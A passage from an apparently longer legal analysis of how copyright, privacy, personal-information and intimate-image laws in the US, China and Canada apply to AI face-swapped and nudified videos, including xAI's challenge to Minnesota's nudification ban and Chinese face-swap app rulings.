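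Tranchin sued in federal court in San Francisco on 9 June 2026. According to The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to “Alter” Influencer Content?* (2026), she says she supplied EBY with promotional content and that EBY instead posted an AI-altered video showing her breasts through one of its sheer bras. A "whitelisting" arrangement let the company publish directly through her Instagram account, so her followers saw the video as if she had posted it.

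Her claims fall into three broad groups:

- **Sexual images and privacy:** breach of California's deepfake law, aiding and abetting the disclosure of a deepfake, non-consensual pornography, and invasion of privacy.
- **Her work and her contract:** breach of contract, tortious interference (wrongly disrupting someone's business relationships), copyright infringement, and violation of her right of publicity.
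- **Other harm:** defamation, negligence, and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

She wants damages, her legal costs, and an order requiring EBY to delete every copy.

The video is a reverse edit of real footage of Tranchin. If software drew the breasts, it shows "computer-generated nude body parts" as hers, which is one of California's three forms of digitization. The old term "altered depiction" would have fit her case almost exactly, but she doesn't seem to need it for protection. Jennifer's case is the opposite, because the body is real but her identity is missing.

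EBY could contest whether the image counts as nude. California's definition requires a visible nipple or areola, so the claim could depend on how much can be seen through the fabric.

Consent under section 1708.86 requires a signed agreement with a general description of the explicit material. In her contract, Tranchin agreed to advertise EBY's underwear and to let the company post from her account, but permission to post, or even to edit, would not establish consent without such an agreement. The contract matters more to her claim for breach, which depends on what changes EBY had the right to make.

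The same consent rule would help a porn performer who had signed a blanket release, if she could first show that the law covers her. Tranchin can show much more easily that it covers her. Followers recognise her, the fake body is meant to look like hers, and the alleged damage to her family-friendly reputation depends on people believing the body is hers.

### xAI's challenge to Minnesota

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Minnesota in late July 2026, a few days before the nudification ban took effect on 1 August. Its image generator, Grok Imagine, lets users edit pictures of real people. xAI accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes, but says that this law restricts too much speech protected by the First Amendment.

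The attorney general's brief lists xAI's main objections. The company says the ban covers some images with no nudity, lacks exceptions for political or artistic work, and applies even when the person shown has agreed. It also objects that even a provider that forbids nudification and enforces that rule can be liable. xAI argues that the law regulates speech by its content, so Minnesota must show that nothing less restrictive would work. It says the state's existing deepfake law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act are less restrictive ways to deal with the problem.

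Minnesota replies that it is regulating a tool, not speech. It says xAI cannot assert its users' rights while claiming to ban those same users for nudifying people. People can still make satirical pictures in Photoshop, and adults who want nude pictures of themselves can take them. The state also argues that the definition excludes parody because it covers only images realistic enough to be believed.

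Realistic satire could meet the definition, which concerns only the body. A viewer can know that a politician never fought in a boxing ring and still believe that the body in the picture is his.

Minnesota has a better answer on whether existing laws are an adequate alternative. Those laws deal with images after someone shares them, but the state says the harm occurs "at the moment of nudification". Molly Kelley, who was targeted by a family friend of 20 years, made the same point to reporters in FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*. The state also cites xAI's own figures, including more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026, as evidence that existing laws are not enough.

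Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. He wrote in the second ruling that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have sued sooner (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The order therefore doesn't show what the judges think of the free-speech argument.

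### Are the New York and California laws at risk?

A win for xAI would probably not weaken either law much. Both mainly apply to people who publish explicit images when they know or should know that the person shown did not consent, and both exempt newsworthy material and protected commentary. xAI's lawyers say that Minnesota should have borrowed its definitions from narrower laws and added similar exceptions.

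California's newer rules for companies presume that a business running a "deepfake pornography service" knew that the people shown had not consented. Suppliers can also be liable if they keep serving such a business for 30 days after receiving evidence of what it does. But the rules apply only to services whose "primary purpose" is making explicit deepfakes, so they probably don't cover a general image generator such as Grok Imagine.

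Musk's social media company, X, has also challenged deepfake laws in Minnesota and California. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reports that a judge rejected an early attempt to block the Minnesota law in December 2025, while Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that a judge struck down the California law. Those laws concern elections, so the rulings give little indication of how a court would treat a statute on sexual images.

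The Justice Department filed a statement in the Minnesota case on 18 August, arguing that the ban goes further than federal law. It took no side on whether to block the ban, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. Gizmodo reports that the department also warned that a patchwork of state AI rules could hold back the industry.

The statement does not override any state law, and the concern about a patchwork of state laws hardly applies to New York's section 52-c, which does not regulate how developers build AI. If Congress overrode state rules for developers, a performer could still sue the person who published the video, unless the override also protected publishers.

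## What can copyright do, and who holds it?

In a copyright case, the owner of the footage has to prove that somebody copied it, but doesn't have to show that anyone can recognise the source person. A matching original file is excellent evidence of copying. Most of the lawyers and legal experts who spoke to MIT Technology Review therefore consider copyright the best option for adult performers under US law, at least for getting face-swapped videos taken down. But the claim belongs to whoever owns the footage, who may not be the person in it.

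Copyright also avoids several problems with the intimate image laws. It covers commercial porn as fully as any other film, and it applies to Cases B and C, which involve nothing sexual. Someone who reposts a face-swapped scene infringes even if they thought the film star was the only woman in it, because innocence can reduce the damages but is not a defence.

### When is an edit an infringement?

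The US Copyright Act gives a video's owner the exclusive right to copy it, distribute it or show it in public, and make "derivative works", which are new works that recast or adapt it. In Case A, a face-swapper who posts the result has probably infringed all of these rights, whether or not the source person has a tattoo. The software changes the face but copies nearly everything else, including the lighting and the camera angle.

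The editor may also have infringed the copyright in the interviews or publicity photographs that supplied the new face, but the film star does not own the porn scene. In R Street Institute's *Selling AI-generated fake porn is (probably) a good way to get sued*, the policy analyst Charles Duan says that the maker of the scene could get a website to remove the deepfake, while the woman whose face it shows could not. Here the source person is, unusually, better placed than the inserted identity, but only if she made the video.

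Case B is just as clear. 404 Media's *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry* describes hundreds of Instagram accounts that put AI-generated faces on videos by models and adult creators, then link to dating sites and paid pages. Creators who filmed themselves could claim infringement, as Paige Davis did when she finally got the copy of her car video removed.

Case C is harder, because little of the picture from Kjetil Krogstad's video may be left in the rabbit video. He could object to the upload, since the rabbit's maker presumably had to copy his video into the software to record the movements in it. US courts have treated temporary copies of this kind as infringing unless fair use excuses them.

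Krogstad might need an expert to prove that this happened. In NPR's *Did FBI Director Kash Patel use AI* (2026), Hany Farid, who analyses digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, discusses some clips that closely resemble the Beastie Boys' "Sabotage" video. He thinks somebody probably fed stills or short clips from the original into a video generator, but he doesn't rule out that the generator had learned the video from its training data. Training data seems a less plausible explanation for a rabbit that repeats a little-known dancer's clip move for move.

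Krogstad could also argue that the finished video is a derivative work because it keeps his setting, framing and cuts. If the maker had changed those too, only the dance would remain from the original video.

No US court seems to have ruled on copyright in a face-swapped video, although a Shanghai court has done so under Chinese law.

### Would fair use excuse it?

Fair use is the editor's main defence. Judges weigh the purpose of the new use, the nature of the original, how much the editor took, and the effect on the original's market. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), a dispute over Warhol's portrait of Prince, the Supreme Court made the defence harder to win by holding that adding new expression may not be enough if the new work serves much the same commercial purpose as the original.

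That is bad for the editor in Case B, because both videos show a woman talking to attract viewers, and the editor has taken everything except Davis's face.

In Case A, the editor might claim to be mocking the film star. But in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court distinguished parody, which has to borrow from the work it mocks, from satire that uses one work to mock something else. A joke about the star does not need Jennifer's scene in particular. The editor has a better argument that the edit doesn't harm the market for Jennifer's video, since people who search for the star's face might never have bought it.

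The rabbit's maker has the strongest defence of the three, though a judge could decide either way. A dancing rabbit is at least a new character, and an audience may find it funny for reasons unrelated to Krogstad. But it doesn't comment on his dance, it competed for the same kind of viewer, and the account used its popularity to promote a course.

### Movement, jokes and style

Copyright does not protect a style or technique, so Sophie Lloyd cannot use it to stop people from playing the guitar as she does. But the "Mila Vasari" clips kept the sound of Lloyd's playing, so they directly copied part of her video, regardless of any changes to the picture.

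US law protects choreography, but the Copyright Office will not register social dances or short, simple routines. In 2019 it refused to register the "Carlton", the dance that Alfonso Ribeiro made famous on *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, because it considered the dance a simple routine of three steps.

Copyright may protect even a few seconds of a longer routine. The choreographer Kyle Hanagami sued Epic Games over a dance that characters in its game *Fortnite* could perform. The trial judge dismissed the suit because the steps at issue lasted about two seconds. In *Hanagami v. Epic Games* (2023), the Ninth Circuit revived it, holding that choreography is more than a series of poses and includes elements such as timing, transitions and use of space. This is the closest US decision to Case C, because an animated figure performed a real person's dance. If Krogstad's dance counts as a composed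 routine, an exact copy of its timing would help his claim a lot.

Elaborate group dances are easier to protect. In GENER8ION's video with the rapper Yung Lean for "Storm," 66 boys dance around the rapper (Stereogum's *Romain Gavras Addresses Slop Copies Of GENER8ION & Yung Lean "Storm" Video* (2026)). Anonymous users recreated the video with AI. Romain Gavras, who directed the original, was looking into legal options in October but admitted the logistics were difficult (ROMBO Magazine's *Romain Gavras Says AI Copies of "Storm" Miss the Point* (2026)).

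Jokes have less protection than choreography. Nobody can own a joke's premise, and comedians often arrive at the same punchline independently. In a suit against Conan O'Brien's television show, a federal judge ruled in 2017 that copyright protected short jokes about the news only against virtually identical copies.

That standard might help Julia Jasunas. An Instagram account called "Aylen Skye", with 250,000 followers, told one of her jokes word for word, including the "ums" and "ahs". Bot Mutiny's *Comedians Say Meta Allows AI Accounts Copying Jokes* (2026), summarising a *WIRED* investigation, says that such accounts had copied videos by eight comedians. One of them, George Brett Olson, posted a comparison on 3 October of his routine and a clip from "Tiffany Sloane", an AI-generated comedian with more than 375,000 followers. Token Runner's *The Joke Thieves* (2026) says that Sloane's version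 had a different punchline. That difference would weaken a claim based on the words alone.

Both comedians might do better with a copyright claim based on their footage. The A.V. Club's *Meta announces "Content Protection" for comedians robbed by AI* (2026) reports that the people behind these accounts use comedians' videos for performance capture, replacing the face, voice and body. If so, they copied the recording as well as the joke.

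Neither comedian is reported to have sued. Jasunas reported Skye for impersonation, and she says Meta, which owns Instagram, replied that Skye was not pretending to be her. A copyright complaint would not have faced that objection, and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has pointed out that the platform already accepts such complaints. Whoever runs the Sloane account wrote "sorry, won't happen again" and deleted the video. An intellectual property lawyer told Olson that threatening to sue was probably not worth the trouble unless Sloane was making millions.

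In mid-November, Instagram began introducing a tool that alerts eligible creators when other videos visually match theirs. A separate tool for detecting copied scripts was still in a limited test, according to Jay Richardson's *At last! Instagram cracks down on the AI joke thieves* (2026). The comedians need the script tool more, because the accounts that copied them replaced the visuals.

### Cindy Garcia's five seconds

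A performer who does not own the footage has a much harder time using copyright. Cindy Lee Garcia earned about $500 for three and a half days' work on a low-budget film called *Desert Warrior*, which never came out. Loeb & Loeb's *Garcia v. Google Inc* (2015) recounts how the film's maker instead used five seconds of her performance in an anti-Islamic film, *Innocence of Muslims*, and dubbed over her lines so that she seemed to ask, "Is your Mohammed a child molester?" An Egyptian cleric issued a fatwa against everyone involved, and Garcia received death threats.

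Garcia asked a court to make Google remove the film from YouTube, arguing that she owned a copyright in her own performance. In February 2014, a Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one. According to JD Supra, the decision also gave her standing to send YouTube a takedown notice, even though she was not an author of the film as a whole. If the decision had stood, almost any performer in Case A could have used it.

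The order to remove the film lasted about 15 months. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the law and facts did not clearly favour Garcia's claim, as required for a court to order Google to remove the film at that early stage. As Tushnet (2015) explains, the majority treated a film as a single integrated work and accepted the Copyright Office's view that an actor cannot separately register a performance within it. If actors could, every extra in a crowd scene might be able to block a film.

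Another difficulty was that an author has to record the work or authorise somebody else to record it. The film-maker and his crew had recorded Garcia's performance. Judge Margaret McKeown reasoned that Garcia could hardly claim to have authorised the film while saying she had never agreed to it, so the deception that had put her in danger counted against her copyright claim.

The court did not rule out that an actor could hold such a copyright, and vLex's *Ninth Circuit Court Of Appeals* notes that the opinion repeatedly mentions how brief her appearance was. A performer who carries an entire scene could argue that her case is different, but she would probably still lose, because a long performance is also part of a single film.

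Judge Alex Kozinski, who had written the 2014 decision, dissented, arguing that the court was taking rights away from performers. Another judge, Stephen Reinhardt, thought that decision was so wrong that the court should have suspended it at once. In *Cindy Garcia v. Google, Inc* (2015), he wrote that Garcia's theory "bordered on the frivolous" and had kept a political film off YouTube for more than a year.

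### Who owns the recording?

Under *Garcia*, a porn performer's old contract may matter less than it seems. Studio contracts usually give the studio all rights in the film, but a performer who only acted in it had no clear copyright to sign away. If a studio owns the video that Jennifer shot around 2013, she would have to ask the studio to enforce its copyright, assuming it still exists and is willing to act over an old scene. The studio's copyright might also defeat her state publicity claim. Performers in many European countries have separate rights in recordings of their work, but US law gives actors nothing similar.

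A performer who films herself is normally the author of the video, and she keeps the copyright unless she transfers it in writing. The same is true of a woman who records a sexual video alone and sends it to her partner. He owns his copy of the file but not the copyright, so she could have his altered version removed without proving that anyone can recognise her. If he filmed the video, the copyright is probably his. If they planned and filmed it together, they may be co-owners, and one co-owner cannot sue another for infringement.

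People in agency photographs are in the same position as Garcia. The photographer or the agency owns the picture, and its subject has no copyright claim if somebody animates it with AI and replaces the face. The owner can even sue the subject for using the picture, as an agency did in 2019 after the model Gigi Hadid posted its photograph of her on Instagram. A judge dismissed the case because the agency had not registered the copyright.

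The person filmed may not be among those with a copyright claim over the footage, as a dispute over a music video shows. In October 2026, viewers noticed that a psychedelic tunnel shot in A$AP Rocky's "Shroom Clouds" looked very like one from a 2019 series. Ari Fararooy and a visual effects artist known as Cache Bunny directed the series, which featured the German parkour athlete Jason Paul. Stereogum's *A$AP Rocky Accused Of Plagiarizing Part Of AI-Assisted "Shroom Clouds" Video* (2026) quotes Cache Bunny's allegation that the makers of "Shroom Clouds" took the footage, "fed it into AI and changed Jason to ASAP Rocky". He said they had left the original grass and shadow intact.

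The video's credits list several "AI artists", but they do not prove what those artists did. *A$AP Rocky Faces Plagiarism Accusations Over "Shroom Clouds" Visual* (Washington, 2026) describes online critics' theory that Rocky's team replaced the original subject with Rocky. Cache Bunny said that he did not know what to do about it, and there is no report of a lawsuit.

If the allegation is true and the two directors own the footage, they have a good claim. They could argue that Rocky's team should have licensed the shot, and the lost license fee would also count against fair use. Paul, the source person, would have no copyright claim under *Garcia*.

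### Sending a takedown notice

Most owners never sue. They use a procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that protects platforms from paying damages for their users' infringements if they remove material when owners complain. It works like this:

1. The owner or an agent sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the original video and the copy. The notice states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and the sender declares under penalty of perjury that they have authority to act for the owner.
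2. The platform removes the copy promptly and tells the uploader.
3. The uploader can send a counter-notice, declaring under penalty of perjury that they believe the removal was a mistake. They must give a name and address and accept the authority of a US federal court.
4. If the uploader does so, the platform restores the video after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has sued by then.

The sender of a takedown notice must consider fair use first, and can owe damages for knowingly misrepresenting the claim. This should not worry Davis, whose original video clearly shows what the editor took.

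Dishonest people can use copyright systems too. Louderback, in *Steal the Video, Fake the Date, Screw the Creator*, describes a court case in Delhi about Meta's Rights Manager, a tool for copyright owners. A Facebook page posts a video, waits, then uses the edit function to replace it with someone else's newer Instagram Reel. The copy then appears older than the original, so the copier can pose as the owner of the original.

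An owner who has sent a notice can also ask a court clerk for a subpoena that requires the platform to identify the uploader. Corey Silverstein, the adult industry lawyer, recently did this for a performer with a well-known tattoo. The subpoena revealed who had posted the video, and that person took it down voluntarily.

### Registration and the cost of suing

A copyright doesn't have to be registered for someone to send a takedown notice, but the owner of a US work must register it before suing. This can be a problem for a creator if an uploader sends a counter-notice and the platform is about to restore the video. The Copyright Office can process an application quickly for a much higher fee.

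Early registration also affects how much the owner can recover. If the owner registered the video before the infringement began, or within three months of publishing it, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. It can also order the copier to pay the owner's legal costs. An owner who registered later has to prove actual losses or the copier's profits.

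Few people who post short videos every week are likely to have registered each one. For them, the advice Olson received is probably sound, because a lawsuit could easily cost more than it recovers. The Copyright Claims Board, open since 2022, is cheaper and can award up to $30,000, but the person accused can refuse to take part. Because Krogstad is Norwegian, he may be able to sue without registering, though courts disagree about whether a video posted worldwide counts as a US work. He would still need early registration to claim the fixed award.

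### Finding copies, and hosts that ignore notices

A copyright owner can complain only about copies that somebody has found. Reba Rocket of Takedown Piracy told MIT Technology Review that copying can be hard to prove if a performer's body has no distinguishing features. Her company's digital fingerprints cover the whole picture, so the bed and curtains can match the original even if the face does not. She says her team often finds videos before its clients know about them.

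The fingerprints are probably less useful against newer tools. In XBIZ's *Porn Piracy* (2026), Rocket says pirates can now change hair, clothing, backgrounds and bodies almost instantly. Each change leaves less for the software to match, and replacing both the person and the setting might leave nothing.

The company's 130 million removals from Google show that copyright notices work on a very large scale. Because the company does not count face swaps separately, the figure does not show how well notices work for source persons. A removal usually takes a link out of Google's search results, but the video itself may stay on another company's server.

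A DMCA notice can't practically be enforced against many of those servers. Rocket says pirate sites often operate from places that "don't really care about US law when it comes to copyrights", such as Russia, the Seychelles and the Netherlands. Silverstein now finds it nearly "impossible" to learn who produced a deepfake, because the platforms' operators hide their identities.

Persistence sometimes works. Jason Tucker, the founder of the anti-piracy company Battleship Stance, told XBIZ that his company shut down 13 related websites, then the 15 that replaced them, then three more before the operator agreed to terms. Duan suggests tracing payments, since an uploader who sells deepfakes has to get paid somehow. Neither approach is realistic for a performer working alone, and neither would do much about someone who posts a single video for free.

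### Is copyright the wrong law for this harm?

Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association to which Google belongs, objected that Garcia was not trying to make money from her performance. It argued that she had repackaged a fraud or breach of contract complaint as a copyright claim because copyright offered stronger remedies. The Ninth Circuit similarly wrote that "a weak copyright claim cannot justify censorship in the guise of authorship." McKeown added that copyright does not compensate authors for emotional distress and that privacy law might suit Garcia's injuries better.

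This is a fair description of what copyright is for, and it matters for damages. Jennifer's complaint is that somebody involved her in another woman's abuse, and compensation for lost subscriptions would not address that. It could also affect fair use, because a performer who would never have licensed a degrading edit will find it hard to claim a lost licence fee, although courts usually accept that an owner is entitled to refuse a licence.

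But most source persons want the video taken down, and a takedown notice does not require a financial motive. A performer who owns the copyright in her footage can have a deepfake removed without saying whether she objects because it costs her money or because it disgusts her. McKeown's suggestion of privacy law is also less helpful to someone whose face the editor has removed, since a privacy claim usually fails if nobody can recognise her.

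The objection is much stronger for people who do not own the footage. A studio may have a deepfake removed to protect its sales, which incidentally helps the performer. But copyright law does not require the studio to act for her, and if her contract allows it, the studio could sell someone the right to put another woman's face on her body.

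## What have Chinese courts decided about face-swapped footage?

Chinese courts have issued final judgments on footage in which an app replaced a creator's face and kept almost everything else. In Beijing, two people who appeared in the original footage lost their portrait-rights claims because viewers would no longer recognise them, but they still won because the app had processed their faces as data. In Shanghai, a photographer won a copyright claim over similar edits.

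### The costume models' case

Liao and Wu (the court published only their surnames) are models who post short videos of themselves in traditional Chinese dress, with period hairstyles and make-up. Early in 2023, each sued the operator of a face-swapping app after finding her videos in it, according to Cao's *Face-swapping app fined for infringements* (2024). The operator had replaced the women's faces and turned the videos into templates in which paying users could put their own faces. The Beijing Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, tried the suits together and ruled on 20 June 2024.

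The operator said its videos came from lawful sources, but offered no evidence. It also argued that the faces in the templates were not the plaintiffs', and that another company supplied the face-swapping technology, so it had not processed anyone's information itself. The court compared the templates with the originals and found that only the faces differed, while the make-up, hairstyles, clothing, movements, lighting and camera cuts were the same.

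This is very close to Case B, except that none of the accounts mentions the women's voices.

### Why the templates were not their portraits

China's Civil Code gives everyone a right in their own portrait. Article 1018, as translated by the World Intellectual Property Organization, defines a portrait as an "external image of a specific natural person" in a video, drawing, sculpture or other medium, "by which the person can be identified". Article 1019 generally forbids making, using or publishing a portrait without that person's consent. It also forbids using information technology to infringe the right by forgery.

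The court explained its reasoning in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of its AI cases that includes Liao's. A portrait must identify a particular person. The face is central, but the court accepted that a distinctive part of the body, a voice or a highly recognisable movement might also identify somebody. It treated make-up, hair, clothes, lighting and camera cuts differently because they can be separated from the person, as another model could wear the same robe under the same lights. An ordinary viewer would therefore identify the person whose face the operator had added, not Liao. Since the template did not contain her portrait, the operator had neither used it without consent nor forged it.

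The court did not explain why it left movement out of this argument. It listed movement among the features that matched but not among those that can be separated from a person, although it had said that movements can be part of a portrait. Presumably it thought that Liao moved much as other costume models do. Someone with a visible tattoo, or a dancer whose style people know, could accept the court's approach and still argue that the face-swapped footage contains her portrait.

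A lot also depends on whose recognition counts. In Liao's case the court asked whether the general public could recognize Liao, but in another case in the same collection the court considered only the members of a photography chat group. One member had used AI to turn another's profile picture into a cartoon figure in revealing clothes. The court held that this infringed the plaintiff's portrait right, because people in the chat could tell who it was from the face shape, the pose and the surrounding conversation. By that standard, which resembles the one in *Cohen*, recognition by Liao's regular followers might have been enough.

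In *Determining Identifiability of Portraits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ruan (2026) criticises Chinese courts for weighing all the features of a faceless image together, which leaves too much to the individual judge. Ruan thinks the test should depend on whether the interest at stake is dignity, identity or property. That could help source persons, because courts can reasonably require that strangers recognise a plaintiff who wants to be paid for her fame, but have less reason to require it when she complains of being degraded.

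A court in Chongqing had upheld Peng's portrait claim against a face-swapping app in May 2023. The company had offered Peng's picture to paying members for face swaps, and the court ordered it to apologise and pay 3,000 yuan. The outcomes seem to differ because this app contained Peng's own recognisable image, whereas the Beijing operator replaced the women's faces before any user saw the templates. If so, an operator can avoid a portrait claim by doing the first swap itself.

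### Why the app lost on personal information

Removing the faces did not defeat the women's other claim, which concerned personal information. The Civil Code defines personal information as recorded information, including biometric information, that can identify a particular person alone or combined with other information. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has a similar definition. A business needs the person's consent, or another legal ground, to process their personal information.

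The original videos showed the women's faces, so they contained personal information. To make the templates, the operator collected the videos and used an algorithm to combine features from a new photograph with some of the facial features and expressions in the original. To do this, the software had to analyse each woman's face before replacing it. The court held that this amounted to processing the women's personal information, and that the operator had needed their consent.

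The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that, in the court's view, hiring another company to do the swap did not excuse the operator, because the operator had decided how, and how far, to process the information. It also didn't matter that the videos were public, because they carried a notice that they were not licensed to any paid software.

That notice could be important in later cases. Chinese law lets businesses process information that someone has already made public, within reasonable limits, unless the person clearly refuses or the processing has a major effect on their interests. If Davis put no such notice on her car video, she would have to argue that putting another person's face on her performance goes beyond those limits.

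The Supreme People's Court, China's highest, issued guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026 that gives some support to people whose faces are replaced in their own videos. According to the court's account of the drafting, judges deciding whether a company may train an AI model on public personal information should consider how sensitive the information is and what uses the person could reasonably have expected when publishing it. The guidance doesn't apply those factors to face swaps, but a judge could borrow them, and few people who post a video of themselves talking expect someone else's face to be put on it.

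### A claim that does not depend on the finished video

The personal information claim arises when software processes the original face, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can recognise the person originally filmed in the finished footage. European data protection law may allow a similar claim.

In Case A, this makes the tattoo irrelevant, because Jennifer's original video showed her face either way. The claim might even apply in Case C, because whoever turned Kjetil Krogstad into a rabbit presumably gave the software a video that showed his face, even if the software extracted only his movements. The rabbit's maker could reply that the Beijing software used the plaintiffs' facial features and expressions, whereas a record of how someone's arms and legs moved doesn't identify anyone. But the maker would still have to justify collecting the video.

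Taken alone, the reasoning would also apply to a broadcaster that blurs a passer-by's face, since the blurring software has to detect the face too. Chinese law addresses this through exceptions, including one for reasonable processing for news reporting in the public interest. In Liao's case, the processing was unlawful because it had neither her consent nor any other legal ground.

A more serious weakness is that the claim may not cover people who share the video after the edit is finished. If nothing in the template can identify Liao, someone who merely reposts it has arguably not processed her information, whereas under copyright law each new copy can infringe. The Beijing court could order the operator to stop because one company controlled the videos and the app and had arranged the swap. If different people had done these things, Liao might have won against the editor while others kept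 circulating the video. She could argue that her body in the finished video is also personal information, but she would again have to show that somebody could identify her from it.

### The photographer's copyright in Shanghai

The Beijing court said that any complaint about the use of somebody's creative work had to come from the relevant rights holder. Sun Mingxi, one of the judges, made a similar point in Global Times' *Beijing court rules 'face-swapping' app infringed on personal information* (2024). She said that anyone who uses the make-up, clothing, lighting and camera work without permission is taking advantage of other people's labour, even if those things are not part of a portrait.

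A photographer brought that kind of claim in Shanghai's Jiading district. According to Kangxin's *Supreme Court Releases 2024 Typical Intellectual Property Cases of People's Courts* (2025), the photographer had posted 13 videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, each showing a woman in ancient costume for about ten seconds. A company copied them into a face-swapping program that ran inside Douyin. Users could watch advertisements or buy a membership to put their own faces in the videos and save the results.

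The court held that the videos were original because of their content, scenes and camera angles, and that the face-swapped versions were substantially similar. The company had infringed the photographer's right to make the videos available online. Changing the face was neither an original adaptation nor fair use. The company also could not defend itself by saying its technology was neutral, because it had supplied the videos as well as the software.

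The woman in the videos was not a party to the case and had no share in the photographer's claim. If she wanted to sue, Liao's claim would be the obvious model. One face swap can therefore infringe the rights of two people in China, and each can sue separately.

Article 1019 of the Civil Code also gives her some protection from the photographer, because even a copyright owner may not publish a portrait without the consent of the person in it. Cindy Garcia had no such power under US copyright law. But if the photographer replaced the woman's face, the Beijing court's reasoning suggests the video would no longer be her portrait, and she would have to rely on her rights over her personal information instead.

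### People recognised by their voices

The Civil Code extends its portrait rules to voices, and the Beijing Internet Court has applied them to an AI-generated voice. A voice actor called Yin made a recording for a media company, which owned the copyright. The company gave the audio to a software firm, which used it to build a text-to-speech product. The court held that an AI voice is recognisable if the public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it to the actor by its tone, intonation and manner of speaking, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*.

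The court also held that owning the recording did not entitle the media company to license Yin's voice for AI use. In the US, a licence from the recording's owner helped Sony defeat Debra Laws's claim. The Beijing court's approach would be much better for performers who have signed away the rights to their footage, at least if the footage contains their voice.

Davis could rely on the same rules in Case B if her followers recognise her voice.

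Courts have continued to protect voices. In a case reported by People's Daily Online (2026), a Hangzhou court ruled against a company that had used AI to reproduce a former employee's voice without informed consent. No reported Chinese ruling seems to have protected a person in the original footage who was recognisable only by her body.

The Supreme People's Court's guidance doesn't fill that gap. Under it, people infringe portrait and similar rights if they use AI to generate and publish a digital image that can identify someone who has not consented. Chen's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes* (2026) quotes a Beijing lawyer who summarises the standard as "identifiable equals infringement". This standard is useful to an actor whose face appears in an AI-generated drama, but it doesn't change Liao's position on portrait rights.

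### Small awards and anonymous uploaders

The Beijing court ordered the operator to apologise, stop, and pay 3,500 yuan (about $482). The payment was compensation, with 2,500 yuan for economic loss and 1,000 for mental anguish, although Cao calls it a fine. Neither side appealed in Liao's case, and the judgment is in force. The Shanghai photographer asked for 50,000 yuan, including costs, and received 7,500. The photographer had withdrawn the demands for an apology and an order to stop because the company had deleted the videos and promised to change its practices. Peng had also asked for more than 50,000 yuan. The operator of a successful app could treat sums like these as a business expense.

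Chinese judgments do not bind later courts as American precedents can, but the Supreme People's Court has given the Shanghai, Chongqing and voice actor's cases extra weight by publishing them as examples for other judges. The Beijing Internet Court is the only court to have published Liao's case as an example.

Its reasoning could apply to an individual who swaps a face at home and posts the result. The Personal Information Protection Law exempts people who handle information for personal or family purposes, but someone whose account earns money from the public could hardly claim that exemption. It would be harder to prove that the uploader swapped the face. Matching footage shows only that somebody processed the source person's face, and the uploader might have received the finished video from someone else.

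The source person would also have to find the uploader. Chinese platforms must check their users' real identities, so finding the uploader should be easier than on a site that accepts any email address. If the video advertises something, she may be able to sue the seller. In another Beijing case, the court held a bookseller jointly liable with a livestreamer who had promoted its books using a lecturer's image and an AI copy of his or her voice.

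Under Article 8 of the 2026 guidance, a victim can seek a quicker remedy, an injunction, if delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. *China Youth Daily* (2026) reports that a court can direct the injunction at the platform or the AI provider as well as the user. The Supreme People's Court gave the example of a person whose face somebody had put into a sexual fake. A source person could ask for the same order, but she would need to persuade the judge that a video in which viewers see someone else is causing her urgent harm.

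## Do intimate image laws in Britain, Europe, Canada and Australia require a recognisable person?

British Columbia's intimate image law protects people even if nobody can recognise them. The main offences in England and Wales and in Australia don't mention identifiability, and neither does the EU directive that member states must soon put into law. A source person can therefore argue that all these laws protect her, even without an identifying tattoo. Porn performers often face a different obstacle, because some of these laws cover only images that a person could reasonably expect to stay private. None of these laws helps in Cases B and C, which are not sexual.

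### British Columbia's definition

British Columbia's *Intimate Images Protection Act* (2023) defines an intimate image as a visual recording of an individual, "whether or not the individual is identifiable" and whether or not anyone has altered it. It must show someone who "is or is depicted as" engaging in a sexual act, nude or nearly nude, or exposing their genitals, anal region or breasts. That person must also have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, both during the recording and at the time of any distribution.

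The words "is or is depicted as" seem to cover both women in Case A, because the source person is engaging in a sexual act and the film star is depicted as doing so. It doesn't matter that the video no longer looks like the source person, although that is her main problem under the US test for digital forgeries. She also doesn't need an identifying mark such as a tattoo, except as evidence that the footage shows her.

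The Act creates a civil claim, not a crime. Someone who shares an intimate image without consent is liable to the person in it. She doesn't have to prove that she suffered a loss, or that the sharer meant to hurt her or knew who she was. The sharer can avoid paying damages by proving an honest and reasonable belief that she had consented, or that sharing the image was in the public interest.

Other provinces define intimate images in much the same way, according to *Intimate Images Protection Act*, Canadian Lawyer's guide to the provincial laws. But the typical definition it gives omits British Columbia's words about identifiability. Canada's Parliament separately extended the federal crime to deepfakes in June 2026.

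### How a claim works

Most applicants go to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that also decides small claims. It usually decides cases on written evidence, including hearsay that a court might refuse. People can apply without a lawyer and ask for a protection order, damages, or both.

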